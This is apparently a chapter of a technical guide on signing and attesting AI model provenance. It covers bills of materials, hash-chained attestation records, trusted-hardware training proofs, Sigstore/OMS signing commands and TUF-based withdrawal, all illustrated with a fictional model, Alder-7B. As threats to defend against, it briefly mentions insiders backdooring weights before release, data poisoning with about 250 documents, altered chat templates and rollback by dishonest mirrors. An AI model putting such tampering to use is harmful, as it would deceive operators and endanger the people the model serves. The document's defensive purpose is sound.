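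The main formats for recording a model's origin are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which covers machine learning models along with software, hardware and services. People call a CycloneDX document about a model an ML-BOM. SPDX has an AI profile, which adds fields for describing models, and a companion profile for datasets.

| | Bill of materials | Provenance record |
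|---|---|---|
| Content | components, datasets, licences, model card | process, parameters, inputs, builder |
| Usual author | the producer, or a tool that examines the finished model | the platform, during the run |
| Link to the model's files | a digest, if the author includes one | the subject digest, which in-toto requires |
| Signature | optional | required from SLSA Build Level 2 |

A bill of materials can also describe a model's ancestry. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model that descends from "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0. The ancestor's entry has a name, a version and links to further documents, but no digest, so a reader can't use it to check whether a file called base-phoneme-model is the right one.

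CycloneDX and SPDX documents are signed differently. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* defines an optional signature field inside the document. SPDX signatures are usually separate files, and ShiftLeftCyber's *Secure SBOM Verifier* handles both arrangements. A producer can also make an SPDX document the predicate of an in-toto statement, as Legit Security's *SLSA Provenance Blog Series, Part 1* explains. Signing the statement ties the document to the model's digest.

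JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a system that collects a model's details automatically, lets authorized users edit some of them, and exports the result as a bill of materials for audits. The export is a useful inventory, but unless it is signed, an auditor can't tell whether somebody changed it afterwards.

A signature wouldn't make the list correct either. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn that programs for generating software bills of materials often give different results for the same input, and that without signatures or an unalterable log, an attacker can forge the list. Their format adds a field for the SHA-256 digest of the model file.

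The two kinds of record work well together. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes putting claims about training in signed in-toto statements and claims about the release in an ML-BOM. The training claims include data, code, random seeds and hardware. The release claims include the file format, any embedded code and the permissions the model needs. This division is sensible because the training platform has the information for the first group and the release team has it for the second. The paper plans an evaluation but reports no results.

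### A chain from the training data

Each of these records covers one step. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain in which each record contains the hash of the one before. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. It is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026. An author can revive an expired draft with a new version, so developers should check for one before building on this draft.

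| Record | Main content | Link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | a digest over all the documents, with claims about licences and screening | none |
| Model weights | digest of the weights, model name and version | hash of the training-data record |
| Quantization, if any | digests of the original and compressed weights | hash of the weights record |
| Deployment | the running copy and its public key | hash of the weights or quantization record |
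| Inference | digests of one request and its answer | the deployment's identifier and the weights digest |

A verifier starts from any record and works back to the training data, checking each signature and hash. If the laboratory later removes a dataset from the training data record, that record's hash no longer matches the one in the weights record. However, the laboratory holds the keys, so it could sign the whole chain again. The chain therefore prevents unnoticed revisions only if someone outside the laboratory has kept the old records.

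The last link is weaker than Sharif's general description suggests. Every record is supposed to contain the hash of the previous one, but the inference record format includes only the deployment's identifier and the weights digest. A bigger gap is that the digest in the weights record covers only the tensors, so the altered chat templates of Fogel and colleagues would pass the check. Alder-7B's laboratory could close this gap by using the root digest of the full manifest instead.

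The training-data record contains the root of a Merkle tree whose entries are the SHA-256 digests of the documents. Sharif builds the tree using the method from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Before hashing, this method puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of digests, so that no one can present a pair of digests as an entry.

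Suppose Alder-7B's training data contains 15 million documents, the number in Sharif's example. To show that a medical article is on the list, the laboratory supplies an inclusion proof: the article's position and at most 24 digests (768 bytes). An auditor hashes the article, combines the result with each digest in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. The auditor doesn't see the other documents.

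An inclusion proof shows only that the document is on the list the laboratory signed. There is no equally short proof that a document is missing. To show a patient that her letter was not in the training data, the laboratory has to reveal all 15 million digests. Even that would be poor evidence, because a copy of the letter with one extra space has a different digest.

The list can also misstate what the model was trained on. The laboratory writes it, and the weights record just includes the hash of the training-data record. The laboratory could train on pirated books and leave them out, or list licensed articles that it never used. It could list a document once and train on it a hundred times. All the signatures and inclusion proofs would still be valid.

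Sharif lists false claims about training data as a threat, but the design only makes such claims harder to change later. The same is true of the licence and screening fields. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model of any size. In a set of 15 million documents, that is 0.002%, and if a screening program missed them all, the record would correctly show that it had flagged nothing.

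The record is more useful in a later investigation, because the laboratory can't produce a different list that matches the old root. If the laboratory publishes the root before training, it also can't tailor the list to the finished model.

### Evidence from the training hardware

The chain lacks evidence that the listed data produced the weights. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) obtains this evidence by training models inside a trusted execution environment. The aim is to make model cards verifiable even if the model's producer is dishonest and controls the rest of the computer, including its operating system.

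Their prototype uses Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a computer's memory as an "enclave". A Python script inside the enclave hashes each input file while reading it into memory, so nobody can replace the file between hashing and use. Spoczynski and Melara's sample code did not prevent this. The script then trains or tests the model and hashes the result. Finally, the hardware signs a statement that includes the result's hash and a measurement of the enclave, which is a hash of the code that ran.

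The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and looks up the measurement in a list of approved enclaves. For each enclave, the list gives a template of the claims it may make, so a program that measures accuracy can't make claims about the training data. A trusted organization can approve new enclaves without changing the verifier's software, although the prototype has a fixed list.

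| Enclave | What the hardware attests | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | how an attribute such as sex or race is distributed in the training data | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| Training | that particular data, settings and architecture produced the model | at most 0.3% |
| Metric | the model's accuracy, fairness or robustness on a particular test set | at most 0.4% (accuracy) |
| Inference | that the model gave a particular output for a particular input | 40% to 3,955% |

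The extreme figure for inference comes from a tiny model that took less than a millisecond per answer, and attestation added 30 milliseconds to that. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then using it to sign the answers. They report that this method adds 0.17% to 1.17% to the time, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%, so they appear to have forgotten to multiply by 100.

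All these percentages are relative to the same job already running in an enclave, so they leave out the overhead of the enclave itself. The experiments also used small models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Alder-7B would have almost 500 times as many. One text model with 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train on the processor. A laboratory would need GPUs with similar protection, such as NVIDIA's H100, which Duddu and colleagues planned to support but had not tested.

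Purely mathematical proofs don't require trusting a chip manufacturer, but they are much slower. Duddu and colleagues cite an example that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the data. Training a simple logistic regression on 262,144 records and proving the training took 72 seconds for one pass through the data.

For Alder-7B, the hardware approach would stop the laboratory from omitting pirated books that the training program had read. It wouldn't show that the listed data was lawful or free of poisoned examples, and Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers for that. They acknowledge that attestation guarantees which computation ran but doesn't guarantee that it was correct. A training program with a faulty privacy method would still receive a valid signature.

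### One signature or several

Alder-7B could now have a manifest, a provenance record, a bill of materials and a test score. The laboratory can put them all in one signed statement, or sign them separately and include the root digest 5be0…93c4 in each. CoSAI allows both, and suggests that a producer could add a model card as an extra field in the OMS statement.

If one signature covers all the claims, an operator has only one file to fetch and check, and nobody can remove an awkward claim without invalidating the rest. But the laboratory can't sign until it has the last test result, and it has to sign everything again to correct one mistake. Checking the signature also requires the whole file, so anyone who needs the test score also receives the details of the training data, which the laboratory may want to show only to a regulator.

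Separate attestations let each party sign its own claims when it is ready to make them. The training platform can sign the provenance record as soon as the run ends, and an outside tester can sign a score six months later. The documentation of DevGuard, a software security tool, describes a team that checks a known vulnerability, finds the software safe, and attaches a new signed statement without changing the provenance record.

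When attestations are separate, someone can withhold one. If an outside tester signs a statement that Alder-7B failed a safety test, the hub can leave it out and everything else will still verify. SLSA's rule for optional fields is that deleting one should not turn a refusal into an acceptance. The hospital can apply the same rule to attestations by requiring a signed pass from a named tester, instead of accepting any model without a signed fail.

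Separate attestations are better for most claims, because the signers and dates differ. The laboratory can also sign an index of the attestations that exist at release, so that an operator will notice if one disappears.

### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI arranges these practices in three levels, which an organization can adopt one after another. The paper describes each level in a few sentences and doesn't define an audit, so the last column of the table is an interpretation based partly on the evidence that Tan and colleagues list.

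| CoSAI's level | What the organization does | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | signs the model as a set of files, without describing its history | the signed manifest, the signer's identity, the files left out, and the model itself, to recompute the digests |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | links the model to its parent models and other dependencies | the digest and signed record of every parent and dataset, and an explanation wherever the chain stops |
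| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | signs detailed records and applies rules to them automatically | the training record with its code, data, sampling rules and environment, the signed test reports, the written policy, and the log of accepted and refused models |

For the hospital's quantized copy of Alder-7B, level 1 requires only that the third party sign its own files, and the signature gives no information about where they came from. Level 2 also requires the third party's record to contain the root digest of the original Alder-7B.

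At level 3, the auditor should ask for an example of a refused model, because a policy that has never refused anything may not be running. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* recommends asking which claims a record can establish and under what assumptions, as well as whether the record exists. For Alder-7B, an auditor might ask who could have edited the list of datasets before the platform signed it.

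CoSAI expects that an operator at level 3 will receive models from partners that offer only a basic signature, and it recommends keeping whatever partial checks are possible. An auditor should find out who may approve such a model and whether the operator records what evidence is missing.

Signing does not make producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when something fails, though CoSAI writes that it does. If the signed record for Alder-7B listed a dataset that the laboratory already knew to be poisoned, the record would be strong evidence against the laboratory.

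## Signing the profile

The laboratory behind the fictional Alder-7B has hashed the model's files and recorded the training process. It must now sign the manifest in a form that any operator can check. The OpenSSF format, OMS, puts the signature in one extra file beside the model and works with several kinds of key.

### The layers of an OMS file

The innermost layer is the manifest, which lists paths and digests. An in-toto statement wraps the manifest and labels it as a model signature. A DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) envelope holds the statement and its signature together, which Red Hat explains saves the producer from publishing two separate files. The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material for checking the signature. For Alder-7B, the file might look like this, with plain words in place of the long encoded values.

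```json
{
  "mediaType": "Sigstore bundle",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": "public key and identity of the signer",
    "tlogEntries": [ "log position, time, inclusion proof" ]
  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "in-toto statement",
    "payload": "the statement with the manifest",
    "signatures": [ { "sig": "the signature" } ]
  }
}
```

The signing program prefixes the statement with its payload type and the lengths of both, then signs the result, so nobody can pass the signed bytes off as another kind of document. The envelope preserves the statement's exact bytes, so the signature still verifies if the operator's software would have formatted the JSON differently.

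The verification material is a certificate and a log entry with Sigstore, or a public key or chain of certificates with other methods. In every case, the hospital must already know which key or authority to trust.

CoSAI considered storing the signature inside the model file, but that would have meant adapting every model format. It also compared DSSE with two older and richer formats, PKCS#7 and COSE. Its more persuasive argument for DSSE is that DSSE is easy to implement. It also objects that PKCS#7 signatures are large, but their size hardly matters for a 14 GB model.

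### What the signature binds

Maruseac and colleagues list three parts of the format: the files with their hashes, a signature over the whole manifest, and an optional section for annotations. In June 2025 they wrote that support for annotations was still to come. They also planned fields for the model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance attributes. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, still describes signed model cards as a future use.

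An OMS signature therefore binds a set of files but has no field for the version. If the hospital asks for Alder-7B 1.1, a dishonest hub can send version 1.0 with that version's genuine signature, and the check will succeed. Until the format has a version field, the laboratory can add a text file containing "Alder-7B 1.1" to the release before signing. The manifest will cover that file, and the hospital can compare its contents with the version it requested.

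Sigstore's documentation describes the statement's subjects as a list of paths and digests, so a verifier must compare the whole list, not stop at the first match. Anyone writing their own verifier should decode a real bundle first, and Red Hat provides a command for this.

### Signing without a stored key

Sigstore's default method is often called "keyless", although it does use a private key. The key exists just long enough to make one signature.

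1. The signing program hashes the model and writes the statement. It should do this first for a large model, because the certificate will last only a short time.
2. The signer logs in. A person uses a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated workflow gets its identity from the platform it runs on, such as GitHub Actions, GitLab or Google Cloud. Either way, the login provider issues a token, a short signed message that confirms the identity.
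3. The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the identity.
5. The program signs the statement with the private key.
6. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a log entry with the time and an inclusion proof.
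7. The program discards the private key and writes the bundle.

The hospital can check the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid.

For a GitHub workflow, the identity is the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The hospital can therefore require a signature from the laboratory's release workflow on its main branch, and an employee who runs a modified copy elsewhere gets a different identity. However, anyone who can edit the workflow file on the main branch can sign as the laboratory, so the laboratory has to guard that file as carefully as a signing key.

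The method also relies on outside parties. A dishonest login provider could issue a token in the laboratory's name, and a compromised Fulcio could issue a certificate without any token. If operators reject signatures that have no log entry, such a forgery must appear in the public log to be accepted.

### The log and the people who watch it

The transparency log is a Merkle tree, so its inclusion proofs work like those for training documents. In a log with a billion entries, a proof would contain about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. The log's operator signs the root. A valid proof shows that the signing event is in the log, but not that the signer had permission to release the model or that anybody has looked at the entry.

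The laboratory has to monitor the log because only it knows which entries should be there. Sigstore advises signers to look for unexpected uses of their identity, and in October 2025 it was developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. Suppose the laboratory released four models this year but finds five entries from its release workflow. The extra entry could be a forgotten test or a forgery. The hospital can see all five entries but doesn't know that there should be only four.

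Monitoring can reveal that a rogue insider has released a model in the company's name, but it can't prevent the release, although Sigstore's launch article presents it as a way to do so. The insider's model will pass every check until the company notices the log entry and warns its users.

Split-view attacks, in which different users receive different versions of a model, remain possible with a public log, although Google writes that the log rules them out and ensures that every user gets the same model. An insider could sign a special version of Alder-7B for the hospital, and a hub could deliver it to the hospital alone. Both versions would have valid log entries. The log's operator could also show different trees to different people, who would find out only by comparing the roots they had received.

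### Choosing a key

A producer can instead sign with a key that it keeps. The simplest kind is a file on a computer. An organisation can add a certificate that ties the key to its name, issued by its own certificate authority or a public one. It can also keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs internally and doesn't release the key.

| Method | What a thief can do | What the signature reveals | Signing offline | Effort |
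|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Sigstore service | sign with a stolen login, leaving log entries | email address or workflow name, in a permanent public log | no | little to sign, but the producer must watch the log |
| Stored key | copy the key and sign unnoticed, perhaps for years | only the key | yes | easy to create, harder to guard and replace |
| Organisation's certificate | the same, until operators stop accepting the certificate | the organisation's name | yes | needs a certificate authority |
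| Hardware security module | sign while controlling the device, but not copy the key | the key, and a name if it has a certificate | yes | needs the device, a PIN and a plan for replacing it |

The main argument for Sigstore is that key management is error-prone. Google doubts that the average developer wants to look after keys and replace stolen ones. A laboratory that loses control of a stored key also has to contact every operator who trusts that key, including operators it doesn't know about.

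A hardware security module is safer than a key file, but careless setup can undo much of the benefit. Sigstore's library connects to the device through PKCS#11, a standard interface, and can read the PIN from a file. If that file is on the same computer, an intruder who gets into the computer can sign while the device is connected.

Privacy is the main drawback of the public service. A hobbyist who signs with a personal account puts their email address in a log that nobody can edit. Competitors can also see from a company's entries that it signed something a week before an announcement. Signing from an automated workflow or a dedicated company account keeps individual names out of the log. A private Sigstore installation hides the entries from outsiders, who then can't audit them.

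The public Sigstore service suits a hobbyist, preferably through a GitHub workflow. A laboratory that publishes its models should also use it, with a dedicated release workflow and a person responsible for the log, unless it already runs its own certificate authority and hardware security modules well. An air-gapped site, whose computers have no outside connection, needs a hardware security module with a certificate from the organisation. It could run a private Sigstore installation instead, but that is a lot of infrastructure to run for a log that the site itself controls.

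### Signing Alder-7B

These commands follow the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool. They assume that the five files are in a directory called alder-7b.

```shell
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
model_signing sign alder-7b --signature alder-7b.sig
```

The second command uses Sigstore, the default method. It opens a login page, carries out the steps above and writes the bundle to alder-7b.sig. To check the signature, a user supplies the expected signer's identity and the web address of its login provider. Here, two variables stand for these values.

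```shell
model_signing verify alder-7b \
  --signature alder-7b.sig \
  --identity "$IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

If nothing has changed, the tool prints "Verification succeeded". In Red Hat's demonstration, the author signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deleted config.json and verified the model again. The check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". That wording is misleading, because the signature on the manifest was still valid but the files no longer matched the manifest.

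A laboratory that prefers a stored key creates one with the program OpenSSL and adds the word "key" to both commands.

```shell
openssl genpkey -algorithm EC \
  -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -out key.priv
openssl pkey -in key.priv -pubout -out key.pub
model_signing sign key alder-7b \
  --private_key key.priv --signature alder-7b.sig
model_signing verify key alder-7b \
  --public_key key.pub --signature alder-7b.sig
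```

The first command writes the private key to disk unencrypted, so this example suits a trial but not a real release. For a hardware security module, the signing command takes "pkcs11-key" and the device's address instead of a key file. The device must hold an elliptic-curve key of one of three standard sizes, and the user exports the public key for verification.

Small differences between versions can make these commands fail. Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a preview edition of the tool, spells the options with hyphens, as in `--identity-provider`. The certificate examples from Maruseac and colleagues and from NVIDIA omit `certificate` after `verify`. According to the documentation for version 1.1.1, the tool uses Sigstore when that word is missing, so both examples need it.

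### When to sign

Suppose the laboratory finishes training Alder-7B on Monday and publishes it on Friday. On Wednesday, an employee with access to the storage could add a backdoor by training the weights a little further, replace them with a checkpoint from before the safety training, or edit the chat template. If the laboratory signs only on Friday, the signature covers the altered files and every operator's check succeeds.

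Signing only on Monday would make later changes to the weights detectable, but the release may include files created after that. CoSAI wants producers to sign early and also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. The training cluster could sign the two weight files and config.json on Monday. On Friday, the release workflow would verify that signature, confirm that the three digests haven't changed, and sign all five files. A colleague would review the template and tokenizer separately, since Monday's signature doesn't cover them.

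The two signatures need different identities, and no single employee should control both. If the laboratory fine-tunes or converts the model between Monday and Friday, the digests will change for a legitimate reason, so the system that performs each step should verify its input, sign its output and record the digests of both.

NVIDIA says it signs its models after training, optimization and packaging, just before publication. The signature protects a model on its way to customers, but can't by itself reveal a change made during optimization or packaging.

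In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders added their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is better evidence for signing early. A short-lived certificate wouldn't have stopped the intruders, but comparing the result with an independent build or an earlier signed record might have.

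Signing a model at the end of training doesn't cover the training itself, and Google, in arguing for model signing, assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. A laboratory can narrow this gap by signing every checkpoint and verifying it before training resumes. The Sigstore project wants training frameworks to sign models automatically whenever a program saves them. Verifying those signatures would reveal that a colleague had corrupted a saved checkpoint, but not that a colleague had altered the data or the training code.

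Sigstore also suggests that hubs could sign unsigned models during upload. Such a signature should carry the hub's identity, because it would show which files the hub received but not what happened to them earlier.

### Requiring more than one person

A laboratory can make sabotage harder by requiring two people to approve each release. The simplest way to do this is to have the release workflow wait for both approvals before it signs. The operator then sees one ordinary signature from the workflow. This takes little effort, but an administrator who can switch off the approval rule can bypass it.

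Two people can also sign separately, and the operator's policy can require both signatures. A Sigstore bundle may contain only one signature per envelope, so Alder-7B would need two signature files and the hospital would run the check twice. This gives the hospital direct evidence that two identities took part. A rule such as "any two of these five people" works the same way and allows for someone being on holiday or losing a key, but every operator has to keep the list of names up to date.

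Threshold signing produces a single signature from several shares of one private key. In a two-of-three scheme, the private key is the height of a straight line at zero, and each of three people holds a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point reveals nothing about it. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, because a point on an ordinary line could give something away.)

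In a threshold signing protocol, each person's computer uses its share of the key to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into a normal signature. With a suitable setup, the complete key never exists anywhere. If two shareholders instead combined their points to recover the key, the computer that did so would hold all of it. The hospital can check a threshold signature without special software, but it can't tell from the signature who took part or that the laboratory used a threshold scheme.

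None of these methods helps if the second person approves whatever appears on the screen. Approvers can't check 14 GB of weights by reading them, so each should compute the digests on a separate machine and compare them with the signed training record. Red Hat's preview has a command that prints a model's digest without signing it, which would make the comparison easier.

### Who signs models

The clearest example of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, which NVIDIA illustrates with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, dated 14 April 2025. The signature on such a copy shows that NVIDIA released the files, not that Meta produced them.

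NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the models. An intruder with full control of that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator can reduce this risk by saving the certificate, confirming it through another channel, and using the saved copy for later checks.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, using an IBM login provider and the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. It tells users to fetch the large tensor files before verifying, because a plain copy of the repository may contain small placeholders whose digests won't match. The page writes the identity in lowercase in its explanation but with capitals in its command. Software that compares the text exactly would accept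 only one of them, so a producer should always write its signing identity the same way.

The evidence for signature checking on public hubs consists mostly of plans. Sigstore designed its library so that Kaggle and Hugging Face could check signatures at upload, and Google planned in April 2025 to build it into hub upload processes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, later reported that Google had reached the prototype stage. These statements don't establish whether either hub checks signatures in late 2026, so a model's availability on a hub doesn't show that it has passed a signature check.

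A producer doesn't have to wait for the hubs, because an OMS signature is an ordinary file that it can upload with the model. To check whether an open-weight producer signs its models, an operator can look for that file, and then for the signing identity on the producer's website. The signature is of little use if the producer hasn't published that identity.

The software is also still in development, and version 1.1.1 of the tool is labelled "alpha" in its package listing. Red Hat released version 1.0.1 of its preview on 27 April 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python packages. The preview can also sign models packaged as container images.

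### Signatures that have to last

People may still be checking a model's signature many years from now, when a large quantum computer could perhaps calculate a private key from its public key. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, calls this threat "harvest now, forge later", although a forger would need only the public key and would not have to collect signatures in advance. He proposes two standard signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A medium-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856, compared with about 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference is negligible beside 14 GB of weights. Campbell also recommends hybrid signing, in which a producer signs the same data with an old and a new scheme and the verifier requires both signatures to be valid. He counts compatibility with older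 software as an advantage, but software that checks only the old signature gets no protection from the new one. His paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiments. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool describes only elliptic-curve keys. Researchers expect SHA-256 to withstand quantum computers, so the laboratory could keep Alder-7B's digests and sign the same manifest again with a newer scheme, but it would have to do so while operators could still trust the old signature.

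## Distributing, expiring and withdrawing profiles

The laboratory's signature on the invented Alder-7B will still verify in ten years, even if the laboratory finds a serious fault in the model next week. An operator therefore needs to receive the profile with the model and have a way to learn later if the laboratory has replaced or withdrawn the profile.

### How a profile travels

| Channel | Main advantage | Main weakness |
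|---|---|---|
| Beside the weights | goes wherever someone copies the directory | whoever controls the directory can delete records |
| Attached in a registry | new records don't change the model's digest | a tool that copies only the model leaves the records behind |
| The producer's own address | doesn't depend on the hub | fails if the producer's site is down or closes |
| Built into a device | works without a connection | the device hears about a withdrawal only when somebody updates it |

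Storing the profile beside the weights requires no new hub features, but attestations added after release complicate verification. IBM tells users to check, before verifying a Granite model, that no files have been added, removed or modified. A test report that arrives six months later counts as an added file, so the operator has to exclude it from the comparison or store it elsewhere.

In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the developer ralphbean proposes collecting the records in one file, model.sigstore.jsonl. Each line is a complete signature bundle whose subject is the model's root digest, and anyone can append a line. In the proposal's example, a company's security team and quality team each add their own records, and the production server checks for both before it runs the model. Teams may also drop records they don't need, unless the producer's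 signature covers the attestations as files, in which case deleting one would break the signature.

Container registries, servers that store packaged software, can also hold models. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's ModelPack specification (CNCF, 2025) covers packaging models this way. ralphbean recommends pushing each signature bundle to the registry as a separate artifact linked to the model, so that adding a test report doesn't change the model's registry digest. The registry computes that digest over its own description of the package, so it differs from the root digest 5be0…93c4, and a policy has to specify which of the two it uses.

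A producer's own address is most useful for small files that change often. The hospital could fetch 14 GB of weights from the nearest mirror and a few kilobytes of status information from the laboratory. To hide a withdrawal, an attacker would then have to interfere with the connection to the laboratory as well. NVIDIA's catalogue doesn't offer this separation.

Thistle's *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* describes a commercial system for devices such as industrial sensors and vehicles. The manufacturer puts a public key on the device, and the device checks every model file each time it starts. Each signature covers the file's SHA-256 digest and signing time. The described check has no expiry date and doesn't compare the signing time with that of an earlier file, so an old model with its old signature would pass. Thistle also signs each file separately, which allows genuine files from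 different releases to be mixed. A device could detect an old model by remembering the latest signing time it has accepted, and a signed manifest would prevent the mixing.

### What a dishonest mirror can still do

A mirror is a server that holds copies of somebody else's files. With a signed manifest, the hospital can safely download Alder-7B from a mirror it knows nothing about. But the hospital can't tell from the signature whether the laboratory has released anything since. A distributor can therefore harm the trust relationship between producer and consumer by serving an old release unaltered, contrary to CoSAI's claim that distributors cannot harm it.

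The Update Framework's *Security* defines a rollback attack as one in which the attacker offers files older than those the user has already seen. Suppose Alder-7B 1.1 fixes a template that leaked patients' names. An attacker who controls a mirror could send the hospital version 1.0 again, with the laboratory's genuine signature, and then exploit the old fault. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the files the hospital already has, so the hospital never learns that version 1.1 exists.

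Both attacks work because the laboratory once made a true statement and can't take it back. The hospital therefore needs a recent signed statement that version 1.0 is still in good standing, and it will notice if the mirror withholds one. A signed notice of withdrawal is not enough, since the mirror's operator can leave it out without the hospital noticing.

### Four lifetimes

Such a statement has to expire, and its expiry date is easy to confuse with others in the profile.

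| Lifetime | Example for Alder-7B (invented) | What changes when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate | a few minutes on 2 March | no new signatures under this certificate; old ones remain valid |
| Signing key | the same few minutes with Sigstore, or two years for a stored key | the laboratory signs with another key |
| Profile | 14 days for the status statement | the operator has to obtain a newer statement |
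| Approval for use | until the hospital's review in December | the hospital renews its approval or stops using the model |

An operator who confuses the first lifetime with the last would reject Alder-7B minutes after its release. The opposite mistake, which is more likely and more dangerous, happens when the hospital's software reports a valid signature and the staff conclude that the model is still approved.

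The laboratory sets the first three lifetimes or accepts the ones its certificate authority sets. The hospital decides how long it will use the model, and may stop for reasons that don't concern the laboratory, such as a new treatment guideline that makes the model's advice outdated.

### How a signature outlives its certificate

Sigstore checks whether a certificate was valid when the producer signed, as its *Timestamps* explains. If it rejected expired certificates, as checking programs normally do, its certificates would have to last months or years, and signers would have to re-sign their models from time to time.

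Suppose the laboratory's certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on 2 March. The signing program sends the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the time, here 10:02. Years later, the hospital checks the authority's signature, confirms that the statement refers to the laboratory's signature, and sees that 10:02 falls within the ten minutes, so the certificate's expiry no longer matters. IETF's *RFC 9921*, a standard for adding such timestamps to another signature format, calls the results "long-term signatures" and says they help prevent signers from later denying that they signed.

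As Sigstore recommends, the authority should timestamp the signature rather than the model. A timestamp on the weights would show only that they existed on 2 March. Someone who obtained the private key in June could sign the same weights then and present the March timestamp as evidence that the signature was made in March.

The source of the time also matters. In the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, the time came from the log's internal clock. Rekor signed it but did not include it in the Merkle tree, so the log's operator could change it undetected. In version 2, a separate timestamp authority supplies the time. Anyone can run one, so a community that doesn't want to depend entirely on Sigstore can use its own.

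The other signing methods that Red Hat describes don't add a timestamp. Once an organisation's certificate expires, the hospital has no independent evidence that the signature was made before then. It must either reject a model that may be good or ignore the expiry date. An organisation that signs this way should obtain a timestamp separately and publish it with the model.

Sigstore's *It’s ten o’clock, do you know where your private keys are?* claims that short-lived certificates and timestamps remove the need for long-term secret management or revocation policies. This is largely true of the producer's keys, although the timestamp authority still has a long-lived key to protect. But short-lived certificates don't help with a faulty model, because its signature and timestamp remain valid even after the laboratory decides to withdraw it.

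### How The Update Framework keeps records fresh

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on earlier research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF doesn't interpret the contents of the files it delivers, so it can deliver model files as well as programs.

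TUF divides the signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys, and each of its files has a version number and an expiry date. The laboratory might set up the roles like this, with alder-7b.sig as the delivered file because the bundle is small and its manifest already covers the weights.

| Role | What its holders sign | Lifetime (invented) | Signatures required (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
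| Root | the list of keys for every role | 1 year | 3 of 5, keys kept offline |
| Targets | the digest and status of alder-7b.sig | 90 days | 2 of 3, keys kept offline |
| Snapshot | the current version number of the targets file | 60 days | 1, key kept offline |
| Timestamp | the digest and version number of the snapshot file | 14 days | 1, key on a server |

The hospital starts with a root file that it obtained through a separate, trusted channel. Its software then works through the roles in order:

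1. It looks for newer root files and accepts each only if enough holders of both the old and the new keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, checks the signature and the expiry date, and rejects a version number lower than the last one it accepted.
3. If the timestamp file refers to a new snapshot, it downloads that and checks it in the same way.
4. It does the same for the targets file, whose version number must match the snapshot.
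5. It downloads alder-7b.sig and compares its digest with the one in the targets file.

To withdraw Alder-7B 1.0, the laboratory removes its entry from the targets file or marks it as withdrawn in a field that TUF leaves free. The laboratory then raises the targets file's version number from 7 to 8 and issues new snapshot and timestamp files. A hospital that has seen version 8 will refuse version 7, which prevents rollback. If a mirror keeps serving version 7 to a hospital, the hospital will notice when its timestamp file expires, at most 14 days after the laboratory issued it.

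A new operator has no earlier version number to compare with, so it depends only on the expiry dates. The snapshot also prevents a mirror from combining files that never belonged together, such as the current list of models with an outdated list of test reports.

Separate roles limit what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because a server uses it automatically. A thief who also controls the mirror could keep renewing the old timestamp and hide the withdrawal until the snapshot expires, which could take 60 days instead of 14. But the thief couldn't approve a forged model without two of the three targets keys.

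He could also sign a timestamp file with a very high version number, so that the laboratory's later files all look like rollbacks. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the laboratory issues a root file with a new timestamp key, and the hospital's software deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when it detects the new key.

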